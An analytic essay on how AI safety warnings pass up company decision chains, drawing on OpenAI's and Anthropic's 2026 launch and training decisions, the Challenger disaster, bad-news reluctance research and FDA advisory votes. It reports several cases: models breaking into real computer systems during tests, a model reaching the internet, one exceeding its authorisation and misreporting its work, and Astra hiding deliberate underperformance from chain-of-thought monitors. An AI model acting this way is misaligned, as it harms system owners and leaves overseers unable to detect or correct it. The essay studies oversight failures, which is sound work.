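A model can reach the Critical level by finding and exploiting zero-day flaws in "many" hardened systems without human help. An executive who wanted to avoid the label could have pointed to Irregular's results and argued that OpenAI's own experts had tested only a couple of targets. OpenAI applied the label anyway on 1 September. In the same announcement, it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, and released the model two days later.

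Nearly all the delay therefore came before the formal designation. OpenAI used the time to train Astra to resist attempts to get round its refusals. In one set of tests using such attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Four private companies also tried to break the safeguards, and none found a bypass serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. In another test, the models had the chance to take a forbidden shortcut based on the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI reported that Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to take it in 56% of trials, while Astra did so in none.

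At launch, OpenAI restricted certain uses more than the model as a whole, which it called the most capable it had ever broadly deployed. It reserved advanced cyber work for a small group of testers, with other vetted defenders to follow through Daybreak. When asked to write a demonstration attack that proves a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks under the ordinary safeguards and 92% under the Daybreak setting for defenders. Keeping this ability from attackers therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's check on who the customer is and what they want.

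Unusually, OpenAI also described how the decision was made. An internal staff report on the safeguards informed "our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient. Under the framework, "leadership" means the chief executive or a delegate, so Sam Altman either made the decision or chose the person who did. The wording suggests that the group favoured the launch, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the group attached conditions or whether any member disagreed.

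That passage doesn't mention the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified about two delays, but neither can have involved Astra's launch, because the trial had ended in May.

### The risk OpenAI accepted with Astra

OpenAI released Astra even though some of its test results were worse than those of its predecessor, Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. The company's monitors partly rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and Astra can control what it writes there much better than Sol could.

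In one experiment, OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught Sol nearly every time, but caught Astra in fewer than 11% of cases. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to underperform in secret, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". A model that can hide its abilities can also mislead evaluators, and everyone above them depends on their findings.

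OpenAI had some grounds for accepting this risk. Most of the results came from tests in which it had told the model to misbehave, and in other tests Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol. In one experiment, a monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every attack. The company also disclosed the problem prominently, in both its short launch summary and its long technical report.

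Outside evidence about Astra was incomplete. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. AISI had limited time and couldn't finish testing how easy the model was to monitor while acting as an agent, the setting where this weakness matters most. Nobody outside OpenAI could therefore tell the decision-makers how serious the weakness was in that setting. Six days after launch, OpenAI added a longer warning to its report that an absence of observed failures doesn't prove the model is reliable.

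### Anthropic's pauses in August 2026

OpenAI's disclosure of its break-in at Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and reported this on 30 July. On 4 August, AISI reported a separate case from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

In response, Anthropic stopped cyber tests of its unreleased models by outside organisations, and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it also paused the reinforcement learning environments it considered higher-risk. By 31 August it had resumed both kinds of test and most of the training, with new software that watches for escape attempts, blocks them and alerts a person. Some high-risk environments remained paused until someone could review them by hand.

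Stopping the tests was a reasonable mitigation, because the tests themselves had caused the harm. But while the tests are stopped, the people who decide on the model's release learn nothing new about its ability to break into computers. If the launch date stays the same, evaluators also have less time to do the same work.

Press accounts made the pause sound somewhat broader than it was. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, whereas the company says it paused the higher-risk environments. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) listed the transfer of 150 engineers alongside the pauses, although Anthropic says the security effort behind the transfer began in April. Axios also noted that Anthropic disclosed the slowdown only after most of the work had resumed. The company again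 did not say who had ordered the pause.

In a later investigation, Anthropic was more critical of its tests, admitting that its checks before release "did not warn us" of misbehaviour this severe. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, had also missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Staff found it in August while gathering records for an independent investigation by the evaluator METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

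Anthropic also withdrew its first explanation. In July it had said that the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks that Mythos 5 ignored strong evidence that the systems were real and acted recklessly. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, though Anthropic cautioned that doubts about the test made it hard to know how worrying this was.

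### September 2026: another halt and a withheld model

The 11-day halt at OpenAI after 20 September was shorter than the summer's pause of reinforcement learning, but it covered evaluation as well as training of the most capable models. Like the earlier pause, it was prompted by a model's behaviour, this time getting onto the internet during training. OpenAI has since set up a "Control Room" system that can stop the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. The system works from the shared infrastructure, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch. IT之家 doesn't report who may give the order.

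On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update of its main model, after The Wall Street Journal reported the decision. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reported its work to users.

Jain described this as a trade-off, CBS News reported. A model that gives up at the first obstacle is safe but not much use, while one that always finds a way may go beyond what the user allowed. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, so a company looking only at usefulness might have called it an improvement. OpenAI got a similar choice wrong with GPT-4o, when it gave good figures more weight than doubts about the model's behaviour. It then promised to let problems like deception and unreliability block a launch, and they apparently blocked this one.

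It isn't clear who made the decision. Jain explained it but didn't claim to have made it, and CBS News mentions neither the SAG nor the SSC. If OpenAI's framework covered the model, the decision would have belonged to the chief executive or a delegate. The SSC could also have required a delay, even if the model was below the company's thresholds. The public explanation is consistent with either possibility, and also with the safety staff having persuaded the product team before any formal body had to rule.

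### GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and rated it Critical. Only selected customers in Daybreak's most permissive tier, which is for approved work such as testing a client's defences, received access. OpenAI planned to extend access within weeks to everyone approved for that tier, according to the Singapore news outlet CNA.

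OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. It also helped them develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, 588 of which were previously unknown. These results are the best reason to release the model to defenders, who can't repair flaws they haven't found, and to keep it from everyone else. OpenAI reported that more people were trying to misuse AI, including groups that try to copy its models' abilities.

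OpenAI had now released two models at the Critical level. These releases didn't break its rule about halting development until it has specified suitable safeguards, because it had specified them by then. For GPT-6 Cyber, the label mainly affected who could buy the model. CNA's report doesn't mention a delay or name a decision-maker.

### Did the chain work, or did it need an incident?

| Case | What prompted the action | What happened, and how fast | Decision-maker named in public |
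|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Apollo's and Anthropic's tests | More training and stronger safeguards before release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the policy |
| Anthropic's training, early 2026 | Its own monitoring | Three days of training discarded; changes frozen for a month | No |
| OpenAI's training, summer 2026 | Mainly the Hugging Face break-in | Two-week pause; largest run held until 28 August | No |
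| GPT-6 Astra | Cyber tests | Some work paused within days; restricted release after 27 days | "OpenAI leadership", after advice from the SAG |
| Anthropic's tests and training, August 2026 | Break-ins during tests | Tests stopped; some training paused for several weeks | No |
| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | A model reached the internet | 11-day halt | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Shortfalls in staying within its authorisation | Withheld before release | No |
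| GPT-6 Cyber | Critical rating | Vetted customers only, from the first day | No |

A defender of the companies could argue that they made the decisions one would hope to see from a working chain of accountability. Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them and without any public incident. OpenAI reacted to Astra's results within days, although it was losing research time and had a valuable product waiting. It then withheld an update that was better in some respects than its predecessors.

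A critic could reply that the biggest interruptions to training came only after models had escaped. Before July OpenAI hadn't applied its monitoring to all training and testing in which models used tools. It later found that the safeguards it already used for customers would probably have prevented the break-in. So the company had the technology but let models run in research without protections it considered necessary in its products. Anthropic likewise admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence in its cyber tests.

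Test results mostly changed what customers received, while incidents mostly changed how the companies trained and tested their models. One likely reason is that a launch has a date and a review at which somebody has to approve it. Training goes on for weeks and tends to continue until something alarming happens, unless the rules set a point at which someone must approve continuing. The main exceptions are Anthropic's rollback in February and its freeze in April, and OpenAI's pause of some work on Astra on 7 August.

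Even the Astra decision is hard to credit to the tests alone. OpenAI got the results only weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, when ignoring a warning about hacking would have been unusually embarrassing. A year earlier, the same results might have led to a longer argument about whether the model had reached the threshold.

The companies also chose what to disclose, and they have reason to publicise their restraint. None of these cases is publicly known to have involved advisers who wanted to stop a launch and a chief executive who wanted to go ahead. Apollo advised against deploying a model, but that model was unfinished and Anthropic could still fix it. GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to a finished product, but withholding it was easier because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

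## Why do warnings lose force on their way up?

The best-documented case of managers launching against technical advice is NASA's space shuttle Challenger. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers who worked on the shuttle's booster rockets advised against launching it the next morning. The officials with the final say had not heard of this advice when NASA launched the shuttle. It broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board.

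Investigators later questioned most of the people involved, so outsiders can follow this warning almost hour by hour. They can't follow any decision at an AI company that closely.

### The night before the launch

Each shuttle had two booster rockets made of stacked segments. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments to keep hot gas from escaping. Cold rubber is harder and takes longer to fill a gap. Morton Thiokol made the rocket motors, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised its work.

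Approval for a launch went through four levels. At Level IV, the lowest, contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready. Project managers at NASA's centres reviewed the certificates at Level III. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, was at Level II, and Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight, was at Level I.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reconstructed the evening in its report. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C), and Thiokol's engineers raised their concern with Marshall in a 5:45 p.m. call. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood them to be recommending a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, was on the same call but thought they were only raising questions that somebody should look into. Lovingood advised him to alert Aldrich, but Reinartz decided not to.

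A longer call began at 8:45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described the coldest launch so far, which had taken place a year earlier with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C). Hot gas had blown past a seal and blackened the grease around almost a third of the joint. Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F.

NASA's managers challenged the reasoning, pointing out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, so cold couldn't be the whole explanation. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked much more, but he couldn't quantify his concern when the managers asked him to. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he added that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, objected that Thiokol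 was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, made their case again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw they weren't getting through. The most senior manager in the room, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason and two other managers then decided to recommend the launch. When the call resumed, one of them read out the reasons. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

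Half an hour later Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich about the weather facing the ships that would recover the boosters. They didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy later told the Commission that the issue was a Level III matter his level had resolved, and that nobody had broken a launch rule. At about five in the morning he and Reinartz briefed William Lucas, Marshall's director. Lucas didn't tell Aldrich or Moore either. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, he said the "reporting chain" hadn't required him to.

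| Who | What reached them |
|---|---|
| Thiokol's managers | Don't launch below 53°F, from engineers who argued for it in person |
| Marshall's managers on the call | The same advice, then a signed recommendation to launch |
| Marshall's director | Some people at Thiokol had worried about the cold, and the matter was settled |
| Aldrich and Moore | Nothing |

Lucas, Hardy and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all testified that they would have opposed the launch if they had known more. Although that's easy to say after an accident, Thomas's claim is at least plausible, because NASA often postponed launches and had called one off the day before due to wind.

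### Misconduct or conformity?

The Commission found that Marshall's managers tended to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them upwards. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, Marshall's official history, the Commission's view was that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

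The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with much the same view. She was looking for a case of organisational misconduct and thought she had found one. After years of work in an archive of more than 122,000 pages, she concluded that the launch was a mistake people made while following the rules. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) explains how she changed her mind.

In 1985, NASA put a "launch constraint" on the boosters after serious O-ring damage. Mulloy waived it before six launches in a row, and neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about it. Vaughan found that at NASA a launch constraint only required an extra review, and that a waiver was the signed record that the review had taken place. To the Commission, the waivers had looked like ignoring a ban.

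Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". Engineers found unexpected damage after a flight and treated it as a possible danger. They analysed it, decided that the joint had enough safety margin and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When the next flight came back safely, they took this as a reason to accept the same damage again, and later somewhat more. Managers and engineers made these judgements together, and the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had helped to write the earlier assessments.

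The Commission also noticed this, writing that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the joint as a problem, then failed to fix it and then accepted it as a risk of flight. So the two accounts differ more about why people acted as they did, especially on the last night, than about the history of the joint. The Commission's report suggests a conflict between cautious engineers and managers under pressure. Vaughan objects that 15 working engineers took part in the call, but the Commission asked only the seven who had opposed the launch to testify. Boisjoly testified that nobody in the room at Thiokol spoke in favour of launching until the managers took over. Vaughan's objection and Boisjoly's testimony can both be true if the other engineers were at Marshall or kept quiet.

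Vaughan's account of the rules is more convincing, because she had years to learn how NASA worked, while the Commission had three months. But her explanation can make the outcome look inevitable. When Boisjoly read her manuscript, he complained, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because Reinartz chose not to follow a colleague's advice to alert Aldrich, and although NASA's culture made that choice likely, he could have decided otherwise.

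The disagreement affects how to prevent a repeat. If bad managers caused the accident, replacing them should help a great deal, but if Vaughan is right, new managers in the same system would probably act much like the old ones. In a new preface to *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015), her book on the case, she discusses similar decisions that preceded the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Those decisions give her view some support, though a second accident at the same agency doesn't prove it.

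AI developers could also get used to warning signs. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correct alarms about training environments as false, which may have been an early form of this. If a company releases a series of models, each slightly more worrying than the last, and no disaster follows, it may come to treat that as evidence that its safeguards work.

### Summaries that leave out the doubt

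Before every shuttle launch, reviewers at the lowest level went through thick packages of charts and argued for as long as a day. Vaughan found that by the top review, the same material had been cut to two pages and ten minutes. The shortened version kept the conclusion but left out the contradictory data and the ambiguity.

Warnings can lose force without anyone lying. Of the shuttle's roughly 60,000 parts, more than 700 were classed, like the booster joints, as parts whose failure would be catastrophic. Senior officials couldn't study them all, and they couldn't learn much from the word "catastrophe" in a memo because it applied to hundreds of parts that gave no trouble.

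The way a problem is classified can hide it from senior managers even more thoroughly than a short summary can. Aldrich told the Commission that NASA's projects had to log each "anomaly" from a flight and send it to his office for formal closure. The booster project had stopped counting O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it no longer sent him those reports. Boeing's directors similarly heard about safety mainly when managers chose to mention it.

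Small losses at each step add up quickly. Suppose a warning has to pass through five people, and each passes it on with probability 0.9. The probability that it arrives is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so five fairly conscientious people would lose about four warnings in ten. To get 90% of warnings through, each of them would have to pass on about 98%.

The sum assumes that the five act independently, that the warning has no other route, and that it arrives whole or not at all. Real chains can do better, because people probably take more care with an alarming message, and a worried engineer can call someone higher up. They can also do worse if the warning arrives in a form that gives the recipient no reason to act, as happened to Lucas with Challenger, or if people in a long chain each assume that someone else has already raised the matter.

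Adding reviewers works well if they look at the evidence separately. If three reviewers each independently miss a problem 20% of the time, all three miss it in only 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

Now suppose that all three reviewers rely on one report, and that its writer leaves the problem out 10% of the time. When the report omits the problem, no reviewer can find it. When the report includes it, each reviewer still independently misses it 20% of the time. The chance that all three miss it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 10.7%, which is about 13 times the 0.8% chance if the report always included the problem.

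Part of this increase comes from the new source of error, which raises the share of problems each reviewer misses from 20% to 28%. But three independent reviewers who each missed 28% would all miss the same problem only 2.2% of the time, so most of the increase comes from sharing the report. A fourth reviewer would lower the figure from 10.7% to 10.1%, and no number of reviewers could bring it below 10%.

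The percentages are invented, but OpenAI uses this arrangement. Its Safety Advisory Group works largely from staff reports, and the board's committee works largely from leadership's reports. Three bodies can therefore approve a launch without all three having checked the original test results.

### Reluctance to pass on bad news

Psychologists call people's tendency to keep unpleasant news to themselves the "MUM effect", from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". In 1970 Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested it by giving 36 people a dummy task. While each was working, an experimenter came in and announced that another, absent participant should phone home for some news, which was described as good in some cases and bad in others. When the other participant arrived, 35 of the 36 mentioned the message. But only 26% of those who had heard that the news was bad said so, while 82% of those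 who had heard that it was good did.

These people weren't to blame for the news and had nothing to lose by telling it. Later research suggests that they may have found telling it unpleasant. *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 people, found that participants were most reluctant to pass on news when it was bad, whether the recipient had contacted them in person, by text message or by e-mail. Their behaviour was more consistent with a private fear of upsetting the other person than with a wish to make a good impression.

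The effect also appears outside the laboratory, though less consistently. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers left apparently lost postcards on public transport in five European cities. People forwarded cards with good news more often than cards with bad news, but only if the message was important, and not in Madrid.

Some people who do deliver bad news soften it. *Straight Talk*, by Stephanie Watts Sussman and Lee Sproull, describes an experiment in which 117 people gave a supposed student good or bad news about himself or herself. People delivered bad news more accurately by e-mail, according to INFORMS's *Delivering Bad News by E-Mail Is More Accurate, Less Painful, Study Suggests* (1999). This needn't conflict with the experiment in which the medium made no difference, because that one measured how reluctant people were to speak at all. Writing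 may make people more accurate once they've decided to give bad news, even if it doesn't make them more willing to give it.

An evaluator's situation is different because finding dangers is part of the job and the news isn't about a stranger's private life. But the evaluator has to deliver that news to people who can affect his or her career.

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 people who worked full-time in fields such as consulting and finance while taking part-time business courses. Most had at some point kept a concern from their boss. According to a summary by Psych Safety, a website on speaking up at work, 34 of the 40 had felt unable to raise an issue they thought important, and only about half were generally comfortable speaking up. They most often held back doubts about the competence or performance of a colleague or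 superior.

Having kept quiet once in a career is an easy threshold to meet, and 40 business students don't represent all employees. But NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* reports a similar finding from a survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. Employees tended to believe that speaking up would harm them and wouldn't change anything.

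The belief that objecting is pointless is harder for a company to deal with than the fear of retaliation. A rule against retaliation may reassure people who fear for their jobs, but it doesn't help an evaluator who has watched the company release three models despite his or her objections and sees no point in objecting again.

### Deadlines

NASA had already postponed the Challenger launch three times and the previous shuttle launch seven times, and the same booster engineers had earlier brought about a two-month delay. Vaughan takes this as evidence against the idea that NASA would launch no matter what, although Mulloy's remark about April has made Challenger a standard example of a schedule overriding safety.

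She did find that the schedule affected what people had time to think about. As NASA flew more often, the booster project's staff worked overtime to keep up with the paperwork. One manager told her that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings. If a parachute failed, NASA lost an expensive booster in the sea, whereas the eroded O-rings had so far cost it very little.

Lack of time also weakened the engineers' case. Boisjoly had been trying since October to get data on how well cold O-rings sprang back into shape. For the call that night, he and his colleagues had a few hours to prepare their charts. Some of the charts were handwritten, and some had not arrived when the call began. A warning put together in an afternoon will have gaps that anyone who wants to reject it can point to.

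The Commission had a deadline too, and Vaughan thinks this led to similar errors. Its members searched a huge archive by key word and so read documents out of context. For instance, they reported that a NASA technician had called the joint's design "unacceptable" in 1977, when he had written that leaving it unchanged was unacceptable. This example is weaker than she suggests, since nobody insists on changing a design that is fine. But the Commission also left out that he had listed ways to fix the design and later helped carry them out.

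For AI, the clearest first-hand evidence of how time affects tests is Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under its safety policy. The review reported four shortfalls, including tests that were three days late. Anthropic also disclosed that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving out these techniques can make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

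In one area, the tests weren't designed to provide the safety margin set by the policy, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale before the next round of testing. Anthropic couldn't predict that far with confidence using its methods, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. It had also replaced some tasks in its test of how well a model works on its own, although on one reading of the policy it should have amended the policy too.

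Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It had recorded the missing techniques in its internal report, so the decision-makers could have known about them. It didn't attribute them to a lack of time, but it did say the three-day delay had led to better tests. An evaluator with a fixed date has to choose between a late result and a worse one, and the worse one is harder to notice because it may look just like a good one. OpenAI's one-week test of GPT-4o raised the same worry.

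### Who has to prove what

Before a shuttle launch, the contractor normally had to show that its equipment was ready. Boisjoly told the Commission that on the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers instead had to prove beyond doubt that launching was unsafe.

Lund, who changed his recommendation that night, described the same thing. He was used to defending Thiokol's readiness to fly against Marshall's questions. This time Marshall was questioning a recommendation to wait, so he and his colleagues looked for proof that the motor would fail, and they couldn't find any. He realised only several days later that the roles had switched.

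They couldn't have found proof that all the seals would fail, because not all of them did. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that five held even on that flight.

In Mulloy's defence, the shuttle had flown 24 times under the existing rules, and he had reason to question a new one that arrived the night before a launch. If every worry that nobody could quantify had stopped a launch, the shuttle would hardly ever have flown. But this worry concerned temperatures at which no shuttle had flown. With so little evidence, the decision depends almost entirely on who has the burden of proof. The launch goes ahead if the engineers have to show that it's dangerous, but it is postponed until warmer weather if the managers have to show that it's safe.

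AI companies have used both rules. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra because it couldn't rule out a critical ability, but it released the flattering version of GPT-4o because the testers who had doubts couldn't support them with numbers.

### Thresholds that need judgement

Mulloy could also argue that nobody was breaking a rule, because NASA had no launch rule about the temperature of the joints. A warning has the most force when it triggers a rule, because the person who receives it then has to act or openly make an exception. Without a rule, that person can accept every fact in the warning and still decide that it isn't serious enough to act on.

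Capability thresholds are supposed to provide such rules for AI models, but they work only if people can tell when a model has crossed one. Anthropic's judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below its AI research threshold was uncomfortably subjective, and the company had already reported the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.5.

Part of the difficulty was the wording of the threshold. In version 3.0 of the policy, it referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI abilities as a whole improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the first.

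In a hypothetical case, an evaluator finds that a new model doubles researchers' productivity, but the company's overall progress speeds up by only 30% because it is short of computing power. Under the productivity reading, the model has crossed the threshold and the evaluator has a very strong case for raising an alarm. Under the reading Anthropic chose, the model hasn't crossed it, and the case is much weaker. Anthropic says the clarification didn't significantly change the policy, and it may always have meant this. But for about five weeks, someone who raised an alarm based on the productivity reading could have lost the argument because others read the threshold differently.

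Even more precise wording will leave a need for judgement, because nobody can directly measure how much one model speeds up AI progress. When an evaluator and an executive disagree about such an estimate, the executive usually decides.

### How much does advice weigh when the decider can reject it?

AI companies don't publish enough about their internal recommendations for anyone to count how often leaders follow them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a rough comparison. It can ask a committee of outside experts to vote on a drug before it makes a decision, but it doesn't have to follow the result.

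Two studies have counted how often the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) departs from its advisory committees' advice. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's advice in 22% of cases, and in three quarters of those it was stricter than its advisers. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 298 votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA departed from 12% of them, but when it disagreed about a new drug, it was usually more lenient than the committee.

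Much of the apparent contradiction comes from how long the researchers waited before counting. The earlier study followed each case for one year. Daval and colleagues counted both after one year and in November 2022, when most of the votes were several years old. The studies also covered different years, and the earlier one included medical devices as well.

| Votes on new drugs | After one year | By November 2022 |
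|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour, FDA approved | 127 of 149 | 142 of 147 |
| Committee against, FDA didn't approve | 58 of 66 | 40 of 60 |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 22 | 5 |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was more lenient | 8 | 20 |

The later column leaves out eight votes that committees replaced with new ones. After one year, the FDA was the stricter side in 22 of 30 disagreements (73%), almost the same share as in the earlier study. It then kept approving drugs from both groups, so it became the more lenient side in most disagreements.

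A vote against a drug therefore worked more like a long delay than a veto. Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median time to approval was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. Companies often used that time to gather new evidence, so later approval doesn't necessarily mean the committee's advice was weak. But the FDA rarely called the committee back to ask whether the new evidence answered its objections.

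Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA departed from its advisers' votes more often when those votes were divided. But in 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after its advisers voted almost unanimously against approval. The FDA was also slow to act against products already on the market. Daval and colleagues found three cases in which it departed from a vote on safety measures, and in all three it declined to take the measures the committee wanted.

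The high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the advice changed anything. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may have predicted what the FDA was already going to do, or that the FDA may have set up the meetings to favour the answer it wanted. The FDA could also avoid a conflict by not asking for advice. The number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021.

A chief executive can probably overrule advisers more easily than the FDA can. An AI company earns money from the model and may lose customers to a rival if it waits, whereas the FDA doesn't sell the drugs it reviews. The FDA's committees consist mainly of outside experts who, with rare exceptions, meet and vote in public, so the agency has to defend itself when it ignores them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks that independence and doesn't meet or vote in public.

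Inside advisers also have an advantage over the FDA's committees, because they can talk to the engineers every day and influence a plan before anyone formally proposes it. If OpenAI reported that its chief executive had always followed the Safety Advisory Group's advice, the group might have great influence, or it might have learned not to recommend anything he would refuse.

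## Who answers for the decision afterwards, and to whom?

Suppose that a month after Calder's general release, someone gets past its filter and uses the model to shut down a group of hospitals. Investigators want to know who is responsible. Ines, the evaluator, only measured what the model could do. The advisory group only gave advice, which was to test the filter for longer. The chief executive followed most of that advice and reported to the board. The directors read the report and saw no reason to step in. Although all of this is true, nobody seems responsible for the shutdown.

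Political theorists call this the "problem of many hands". *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) argued that when many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing and described three more barriers to accountability. Developers can dismiss errors as "bugs", people can blame the computer, and companies can own software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisited all four barriers for machine learning.

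Blaming the computer is even easier when it acts by itself. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but people had set up the test and run it without the monitoring that might have stopped the models.

### Three excuses

Dennis Thompson returned to the problem decades later in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). He holds people responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and didn't act in ignorance or under compulsion. He then goes through the excuses that officials give and finds most of them weak.

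A person is still responsible for a decision even if somebody else would have made the same one. Otherwise, each possible replacement could use the same excuse, and nobody would be responsible. AI companies make a similar argument when they say that a rival will release a comparable model anyway. That can be a fair point about how much harm a release adds, but the company is still responsible for releasing its model.

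Another excuse is ignorance. Thompson accepts it only if the person wasn't negligent or avoiding the information. An executive who didn't foresee the exact mistake is still responsible if he or she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for instance because staff were under pressure to finish quickly. Calder's chief executive had halved the time for finding ways past the filter, so she can't defend herself by saying that nobody had told her about this one.

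Officials also often say that they had no choice. Usually they had options but disliked all of them, and they are still responsible for the one they took.

Responsibility is also easier to assign when the outcome is described narrowly. One identifiable person at Calder cut the second week of testing, but nobody there can answer for the whole hospital shutdown, which also required an attacker and perhaps careless hospital administrators. Calder is an easy case because she departed from her advisers' recommendation, which makes her part in the decision clear. If she had followed it and the filter had still failed, she could have said that she relied on the experts, and they could have said that the decision was hers.

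Thompson thinks that in such cases we should look beyond the individual decision to the people who designed the process, or who knew it was flawed and could have changed it. He would appoint specific people to oversee an organisation's structure, so that everyone knows afterwards who should have spotted the flaw. These overseers need independence and detailed knowledge, but he admits that the two conflict, since the people who know a company best tend to have friends there.

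To repair a process, investigators have to find out who decided what. Thompson criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for refusing to do this. Its report contained phrases like "Information was not shared", which didn't show reformers whose job needed changing. One of its chairmen defended this by saying that if the report had blamed a senior official by name, the press would have written about nothing else. That's probably true, but investigators can identify the role without publishing the name.

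The AI companies also don't identify who made the decisions they describe. OpenAI wrote that "we" decided to launch the flattering version of GPT-4o, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed who ordered its training pauses. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the person who made a bad decision ignored a warning or held a role in which they never received one.

### Blame that lands on the nearest person

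Sometimes an organisation blames the person who was closest to the accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which is built to absorb the force of a crash. She argues that people blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system, and that this protects the system's reputation.

Her main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off water to part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

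Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators had made things worse, but the control room had no direct gauge for the water level they needed to know. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The clogged part had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

Elish also mentions the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver behind the wheel had been looking at her phone. It also found that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, so somebody at Uber had made a mitigation decision. Prosecutors concluded in 2019 that the company wasn't criminally liable, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

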